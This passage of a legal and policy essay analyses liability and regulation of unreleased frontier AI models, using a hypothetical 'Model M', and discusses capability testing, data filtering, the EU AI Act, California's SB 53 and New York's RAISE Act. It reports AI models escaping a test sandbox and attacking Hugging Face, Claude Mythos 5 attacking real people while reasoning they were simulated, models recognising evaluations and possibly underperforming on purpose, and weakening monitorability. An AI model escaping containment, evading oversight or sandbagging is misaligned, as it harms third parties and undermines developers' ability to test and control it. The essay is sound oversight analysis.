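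The nuisance claim could survive if a judge compared the test environment to the naphtha warehouse. But everybody in 1857 knew that naphtha burns, whereas before July 2026 a court would have needed expert evidence that a model could escape and would do damage if it did. OpenAI's experts would have disagreed. The escapes have made the next nuisance claim easier to bring, even against a developer whose own models have never escaped.

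The non-profits' case depends least on the escapes, because it rests mostly on what may happen in future. It is also the hardest to win. The non-profits must persuade a judge that disaster is likely enough to justify halting a whole industry's research, and California judges may decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. An order to test models only in properly isolated environments would be much easier to justify and supervise.

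### Model M, before and after a theft

Nobody can recover damages over Model M under *Rylands*, section 20 or negligence law, because nothing has escaped and nobody has been hurt. Hacking law does not apply either, since the model has not entered anyone's computer. Section 1714.46 would matter only if someone sued the company over actual harm.

If thieves copied Model M and used it to kill people, *Rylands* would still help the victims' families little, because it does not cover personal injury. A court might also find that the model had not escaped, since the original weights would still be on the server. The Alaskan explosives case would help the families more if an American court accepted that keeping such a model was abnormally dangerous. The company would reply that dynamite explodes where it is stored, whereas a stolen model can kill people only after someone uses it to make a pathogen.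 Negligence would still be the simpler claim if the families could prove poor security.

Before any theft, the company is mainly exposed to a public nuisance claim or a request for an injunction. A judge who required harm to be highly probable would refuse to intervene if the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,700, as estimated earlier. Under Justice Ryan's approach, the possible death of 10,000 people might be enough to justify intervention, particularly if the company could cut the risk cheaply.

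Even then, the judge would have little reason to condemn the original training, because an injunction addresses future danger. The sensible order would require better security and a properly isolated test environment. Isolation is important because models escaped from testing in July, and a company that keeps testing Model M takes a risk it would avoid by only storing it.

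## Proving what an unreleased model can do and what its makers knew

LASST has to prove that people at OpenAI knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that their models would leave the test environment. A prosecutor who wanted to charge the maker of Model M would face a similar problem, but would first have to prove what the model can do. Prosecutors in explosives cases rarely have this difficulty, because a chemist can analyse ten grams of HMTD and tell the jury what it is, but nobody can analyse a file of weights that way.

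### How testers measure a capability

An investigator would start with the developer's ordinary tests. In biology these are often written questions about laboratory problems, and in hacking they are practice systems with planted flaws. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but strong models soon pass nearly all of them, and the investigator can then no longer tell from the results how much more a model could do. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model failed some, but METR still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

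Anthropic had the same trouble with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had passed most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 of its staff, that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR found that conclusion inadequately supported.

Ordinary tests also measure a model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will score badly, although a thief could train the refusals away. An investigator would therefore want results from a copy that testers had fine-tuned on the dangerous subject and given tools such as web search. OpenAI ran tests of this kind in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how testers made a copy as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The copy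 still scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be under its danger threshold, and this result contributed to the decision to publish.

A high score may matter little if people could do as well with a search engine. To measure what a model adds, testers compare people who have it with people who don't. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

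Writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few finishers, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the models in it are now well out of date. The result is still a good reason for a court to ask whether a test of Model M measured written answers or laboratory work.

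### Why the result depends on effort

Suppose a model finds a working attack on a bank's software in 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably report that it failed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Extra attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as when a program either opens a database or doesn't. They help less in biology, where a wrong step may waste weeks and a beginner may not notice it.

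A test result depends on more than the number of attempts. A careful expert witness would therefore state the conditions under which Model M showed the capability, rather than testify simply that it "has the capability". Those conditions include who used the model, for what task, with which tools, and after how much further training. If the model succeeded, she could be sure that it can do the task under those conditions, but if it failed, she would know only that these testers did not get it to succeed.

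Developers often report inconclusive results about whether a model has a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A prosecutor could not treat that as a finding that the models would help, but it does prove that the companies were aware of the possibility, which matters for recklessness.

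Results also depend on which version the testers examined. Outside testers have usually received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development, and that outsiders need the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the argument is strong for unreleased models, because a model that its maker keeps in storage may never reach the stage at which outsiders have usually been given access.

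### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly describe their situation as a test in their reasoning, and they may behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured this in an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

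Anthropic uses a stricter measure, counting a case only if the model's internal activity links recognition of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in March. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that test recognition might weaken the company's evidence of good behaviour.

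A model's ability to recognise a test casts more doubt on evidence about what it tends to do than on evidence about what it can do. If Model M writes a correct laboratory procedure during a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognises the test. A low score is less reliable, because the model might be underperforming on purpose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, found that models could do this when prompted to but found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026). By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed. A developer who relies on low scores would have a better defence if its testers had also fine-tuned the model to do the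 task, since fine-tuning often brings out abilities that a model has not shown.

An alarming result can be important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real, though a developer might try to dismiss it for that reason. In an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A company that ignored a similar result could hardly claim later that it had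 no warning.

### What METR could not confirm

Courts may have to rely on outside experts to check a developer's account. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give some idea of how much such experts can establish. The report covered models up to July 15, including one that Anthropic had used only internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from badly behaved models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

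But the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

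METR had far more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

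A court could order a developer to hand over such evidence and could hear it in private, whereas METR depends on what companies agree to show it. But even if a judge had every document, two honest experts might still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. In a criminal trial, that disagreement alone could be enough for an acquittal.

### Could the developer have foreseen the danger?

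Before an expensive training run, developers usually train smaller models and extrapolate from their results to the larger one. This method works well for predicting a model's average error in next-word prediction, but much less well for predicting particular skills. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed earlier data on how performance at specific tasks improved with scale, and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

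One reason is that many tasks require a series of correct steps. If a procedure has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, the chance of completing it is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

A developer who saw only the completed procedures of the two weaker models would think the skill was almost absent, although each model was steadily improving. Measuring single steps would have given some warning.

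It is also hard to predict which data will produce which skill. According to Bengio and colleagues, the general link between larger, more varied datasets and better performance is well established, but the effect of particular data on particular abilities is not. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability grew out of training in coding and reasoning. Broad trends can still help predict a model's overall capability. METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 was roughly as capable as the trend implied, so a developer could reasonably have expected a model about that strong without knowing which tasks it would do well.

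A defendant can be liable in negligence without having been able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held in 1963 that the Post Office was liable, because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable even though an explosion was not. Similarly, a developer whose last model could almost coach a beginner in biology should foresee that a stronger one may manage it, even if nobody can predict its score.

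### Choosing to leave a skill out

Foresight matters more if the developer could have done something about the danger. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested one precaution, removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the data for some of them. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents and a small classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

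The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, about as much as in two thousand long books. Existing methods that suppress knowledge after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of such methods.

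Filtering has limits, though. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, so a thief with the right scientific papers, or a model with a search tool, could get around much of the protection. Model M also involved roughly 20,000 times as much computation as the models in the experiment, and a very capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can hardly be sure of finding every harmful document in a vast dataset, and that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The loss of useful abilities also depends on the skill being filtered. Removing everything useful to a hacker would leave a poor coding model, and the biology filter might remove some information that biologists would find useful.

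The experiment matters to lawyers mainly as evidence of the reasonable alternative design that American rules on design defects usually require. A family suing over a released model could now point to a published method, its cost and its measured effect, but would still need an expert to testify that it would have worked on a model of Model M's size. The paper's date also matters in a negligence case. A developer that planned its training in 2026 would find it hard to claim that nobody had thought of filtering, though the claim would be more plausible from one that finished training in early 2025. A court might also ask why a company that knew of the method decided against it.

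### What the makers knew

The same documents can prove different things about a developer's state of mind, depending on who read them and when.

| Mental state | What someone must show about the developer | Records likely to prove it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | It wanted the model to help people cause harm | Training goals, specially chosen data, messages about the planned use | It wanted the skill for a safety experiment |
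| Knowledge | It was aware that the model had the dangerous skill | Test results, lists of who received them, minutes of meetings | Only a heavily modified copy showed the skill |
| Recklessness | It recognised a serious risk and accepted it without good reason | Forecasts, staff warnings, rejected requests for better security | It looked into the risk honestly and thought it small |
| Negligence | A careful developer would have noticed the danger and acted | Published research, other companies' practice, gaps in testing | No developer took that precaution at the time |

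Intention is the hardest to prove against an ordinary developer. A company that trains a model on weapons data intends it to have weapons-related skills, but may want them only for research on defences. The prosecutor would therefore also need evidence of what the company planned to do with the model.

Evidence of what a developer knew can come from public remarks as well as laboratory files. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards because "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". After that statement, the company could not plausibly deny that it knew of a biological danger in its models. The statement would also help the company against a charge of recklessness, because it gives the trial results as the reason for the safeguards.

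In a large company, several people may each know part of the truth, as they did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court ruled that a jury could add together what different employees knew. Other judges have been reluctant to combine employees' partial knowledge to establish guilty intent. The lists of who received a test result may therefore matter as much as the result.

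A company also cannot always protect itself by avoiding the evidence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The US Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. A developer that hired outsiders to test its model, but hid a fine-tuned version it believed was dangerous, would be acting in much the same way. A developer that merely did too little testing would usually be negligent.

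Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to catch questions about biological weapons were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If nobody noticed, nobody consciously took the risk, so the gap could not support a charge of recklessness. But if the gap had led to an injury, a claimant could ask why a company that considered the filters necessary went almost a year without checking that they were on.

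Investigators need complete records, but finding the relevant ones is hard even for the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for test runs that had reached real computers missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A court should therefore be wary when a developer says it searched its files and found nothing, unless the developer also explains which files it searched and how.

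### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the company's safety policy. The policy required special safeguards to stop models at that level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. If that was true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

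OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. But it acknowledged that its policy was ambiguous on this point and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the policy was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it.

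OpenAI's position could be weak even if it was right about the model. It wrote the policy, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results, so it could resolve each doubt in its own favour. If the lack of a good test counts as evidence that a model is safe, a developer also has less reason to build one. The policy could have avoided this by requiring the safeguards until OpenAI showed that the model lacked autonomy. Some harmless models would then have been subject to the safeguards, but OpenAI could have lifted them once it had better evidence.

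An investigator trying to prove that OpenAI knowingly broke its policy would look at when the company adopted its interpretation of that policy. Drafts and emails from before the tests might show that staff had always read it that way, which would suggest an honest disagreement about wording. If the interpretation first appeared after the model scored "high", the investigator would have a much stronger case. In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny that his office was investigating.

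### Model M on the evidence

For Model M, an investigator would first ask how the testers reached their conclusion. If beginners with the model did far better at realistic tasks than beginners without it, the prosecutor would have strong evidence of the capability. If only a fine-tuned copy gave dangerous help, the company could object that the stored model does not. That objection would be weak in a case about poor security, because the company would know that a thief could fine-tune the stolen weights in the same way.

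The company's suspicion before training could amount to recklessness if its own forecasts suggested the danger was serious and it went ahead without a good reason. Suppose a planning document put the chance of dangerous biological skill at 30% and recorded that a manager rejected a biology filter because it would delay training by a week. A prosecutor would want that document more than any test result, since it shows both the risk the company foresaw and why it accepted that risk. The same forecast would be much less damaging if the company had tried a filter and found that it made the model useless for medicine.

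The dated test report would prove that the company knew about the capability when it decided to keep the weights. The prosecutor would still need security reviews and records of attempted break-ins to prove what the company knew about the chance of theft.

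## Which AI laws apply before a model is released

To convict the maker of Model M, a prosecutor would have to prove what people at the company knew. A regulator often has to prove less, because a company can break a duty to report a training run or follow a security plan without meaning harm and before anyone is hurt. Several laws now impose such duties on AI developers. Some duties begin with training, and others only when a developer uses a model for real work or supplies it to someone else.

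### Two early attempts to regulate training

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as many. Companies had to report how they protected the training run, who held the weights and the results of their safety tests. These duties applied before release, but the order gave officials no power to stop a dangerous run or require better security. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

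In August 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer could then have tested the model, but could not have released it or used it for other work if there was an unreasonable risk of a disaster such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

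Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He was right that the bill would not have covered a small model trained on dangerous biology. That is a reason to add a rule for small biological models, as Biden's order had done, but not to exempt large models.

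### How soon a training run passes the thresholds

Model M has 10¹² weights, and the company trained it on 8 × 10¹³ tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. The total is

6 × 10¹² × 8 × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the run lasted 100 days at a steady rate, the computers performed 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The total passed 10²⁵, the threshold for the European Union's strictest rules on general models, on about day 2, and 10²⁶, the threshold in California and New York, on about day 21.

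The company had to think about the law before those days, because it had to reserve the chips months ahead and so knew roughly how much computation it would use. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, so this duty could arise before training starts. California's law covers a developer that has begun a training run and intends to pass 10²⁶ operations.

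A small model fine-tuned on pathogen research would fall far below either threshold. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, more models with that ability also fall below a fixed threshold.

### When the EU AI Act begins to apply

The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is roughly the weights, from an AI system, which adds whatever people need to use them, such as a chat window or access to other software. The Act applies to a system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but to a general-purpose model only once a company places it on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before either event. On those provisions alone, the Act would not apply to Model M.

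But the rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also cover what happens before a sale. The Act presumes that such models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks from developing the models as well as from selling them, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main stretch of training on text. According to LexisNexis, the Commission accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties, such as notification, apply during development.

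The European Commission has been inconsistent about whether the EU AI Act applies before a model is released. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission said the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Yet the Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists research, development and prototyping before release among the exemptions. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise concludes that planning and training a model do not in themselves bring it under the Act.

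One way to reconcile these statements is to make the duties depend on whether the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. A developer that does must start assessing the risks during training, because it could hardly do so properly afterwards. A developer that never intends to may have no duties at all. The difficult case is a developer that changes its mind. Suppose the company trained Model M as a product for European customers and shelved it after seeing the test results. The Commission would argue that the duties began with training and continued until the company retired the model. The company would answer that the Act never applied because it never supplied the model.

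The Act's wording favours the company, since placing a model on the market is what triggers the duties, but the Act's purpose favours the Commission. If shelving a model ended every duty, a developer could avoid scrutiny of the models its tests had shown to be most dangerous by keeping them to itself.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act, covers the early stages more clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle, and to keep developing or using a model only if they find those risks acceptable. But each signatory sets its own standard of acceptable risk, and the Code cannot extend the Act to a model the Act does not cover.

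### Internal use in Europe

Suppose a developer in San Francisco lets engineers in its Dublin office use an unreleased model to write product code. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to this use.

The simplest argument for applying the Act is that "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Dublin engineers are using a system their employer built and made available to them. The Act also covers anyone in the Union who uses an AI system under their own authority, whoever built it. If the system ran only in San Francisco but staff in Dublin used its research results, the Act might still apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union.

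Pistillo also considers a bolder argument, that using a model internally can itself count as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines list some use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the phrase, and few people would say that a tool used only inside a company is on the market.

The main argument against covering internal use is that the model rules, unlike the system rules, do not mention "putting into service". Pistillo replies that under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and access to files before it can do much useful work, so serious internal use nearly always involves a system. Pistillo adds that without this reading, the Act could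 cover a modest model used internally but miss a far more capable general one.

However, recital 97 also contains the company's best reply, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. A developer's duties do not apply to its own model if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. The outcome may depend on how much the developer's products rely on the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code. A company that relies on an unreleased model to that extent would struggle to argue that the model is not essential to providing its products.

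The developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models built and put to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow, and in the preamble EU lawmakers also distinguished scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo looks for the dividing line in EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model built to show how deception arises would qualify, but a model that speeds up work on the next commercial model would not, even if all its users were scientists.

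Pistillo's case for covering the Dublin engineers is fairly strong, because they are doing product work in the Union. The case is much weaker for a model that a company only stores and tests, because Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as excluding testing before any deployment, internal or external.

Kwon and Casper agree that the Act probably covers most internal use, but they point out that the Code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when the developer places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. They might learn of a serious accident without learning of the earlier test results that had shown the risk.

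### What California and New York require

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

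California's SB 53 applies to storage and internal use as well as release. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, alongside developing, using and deploying it. But the law does not require any particular level of security or forbid anyone to train or keep a dangerous model. A developer mainly has to make promises, keep them, and avoid misleading the public about the risks.

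A large developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". A company might let ten engineers try a model in January, connect it to the code base in February and have most of its staff relying on it by March, without any single day on which a review was clearly required.

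New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike California, New York will require large developers to register with its financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. State officials will therefore know which companies to watch, but not which models each company keeps. Registration also partly solves a problem that Kwon and Casper describe as circular, because officials can demand information only from companies they know the law covers, but may need that information to identify those companies.

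Kwon and Casper also object that officials in both states receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and cannot check them independently. Each company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A company that fine-tunes a model every day can call each change minor, even if the changes together make a harmless model dangerous. California partly compensates by protecting employees who report serious risks, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

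The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue promised strong security in its framework and then refused to spend £5 million on it. A single California penalty would be less than the cost of the security. If the AI Act applied, the maximum fine would be 3% of revenue, or $600 million.

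Federal officials have tried to block such state laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026.

### Why OpenAI may not have had to report the July break-in

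California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law shortens the 15 days to 72 hours. But both laws, and Illinois's SB 315, define such incidents very narrowly, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: theft of weights or other tampering that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

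The fourth kind requires no injury. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all these conditions. The models got past OpenAI's restrictions, but it is hard to say whether they deceived OpenAI or simply used every available way to find the answers. Showing that the break-in increased catastrophic risk would be even harder. The attack proved that the models could hack a real company, which is far less harmful than killing 50 people.

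KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to find out whether its models would deceive the company and attack an outsider. If the company had no duty to report, it was probably because the incident did not meet the law's conditions on deception or catastrophic risk.

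The definition also works badly as a warning system. Nobody can tell whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe without investigating it, and reports are supposed to make that investigation possible. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report thefts of models and losses of control even if nobody was harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or poor security. Companies could take longer over the less urgent reports and send them in confidence, which would make a wider duty easier to meet.

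OpenAI disclosed the attack five days after Hugging Face announced it, and shared more than the law would have required, since a compulsory report needs little beyond the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena note a problem with relying on voluntary disclosure: the most open companies attract the most scrutiny.

### The first European test

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order a recall. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules for these evaluations, including how companies must give officials and outside experts access to their models.

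By September the Commission had sent developers its first formal requests for information, about security, independent testing and monitoring after sale. News emerged in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office sent them because it judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

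Whether the Act applied to those tests is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews that set out both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test.

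An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why a regulator would want the power, but not that the Act grants it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to anyone. Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this applies because OpenAI's models attacked a real company. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its models in a closed environment.

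The Commission would do better to rely on its own guidelines, which treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a developer sells one version in Europe and loses control of an unreleased version from the same run, the Commission can argue that the loss of control occurred during the life cycle of a model already on the market. The developer then could not rely on an exclusion for work before a sale. This argument would not cover a research model trained separately from everything the developer sells.

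The Commission appears to think that some duties apply during testing. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a report required under the Act about an incident in May, in which models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life cycle, so on the Commission's view, Europe's reporting duty is wider than California's.

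*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory is better than the official's because it concerns what the companies did before the escapes and does not depend on treating an escape as a sale.

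Both companies have good reason to cooperate, whatever they think of the Act's scope. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined simply for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its strongest remedies suit products better than stored models, since a recall has no effect on a model that nobody outside the company has. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems. That restriction would have been more useful before the July break-in than any power over sales.

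### Model M at each stage

Suppose Model M's maker is a large Californian company that once hoped to sell the model in Europe. Training the model was lawful under all these laws, including the two that no longer apply or never took effect. The company had to publish a safety framework under California law, and it should have notified the European Commission about the training run. If it trained the model partly in New York after the RAISE Act took effect, it would also have had to register first.

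Storing the weights is also lawful. California requires the company to follow its own published plan for securing them, so the attorney general would check the company's security against that plan. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less in it. If thieves copied the weights, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until someone was injured, and by then the thieves could have made a pathogen.

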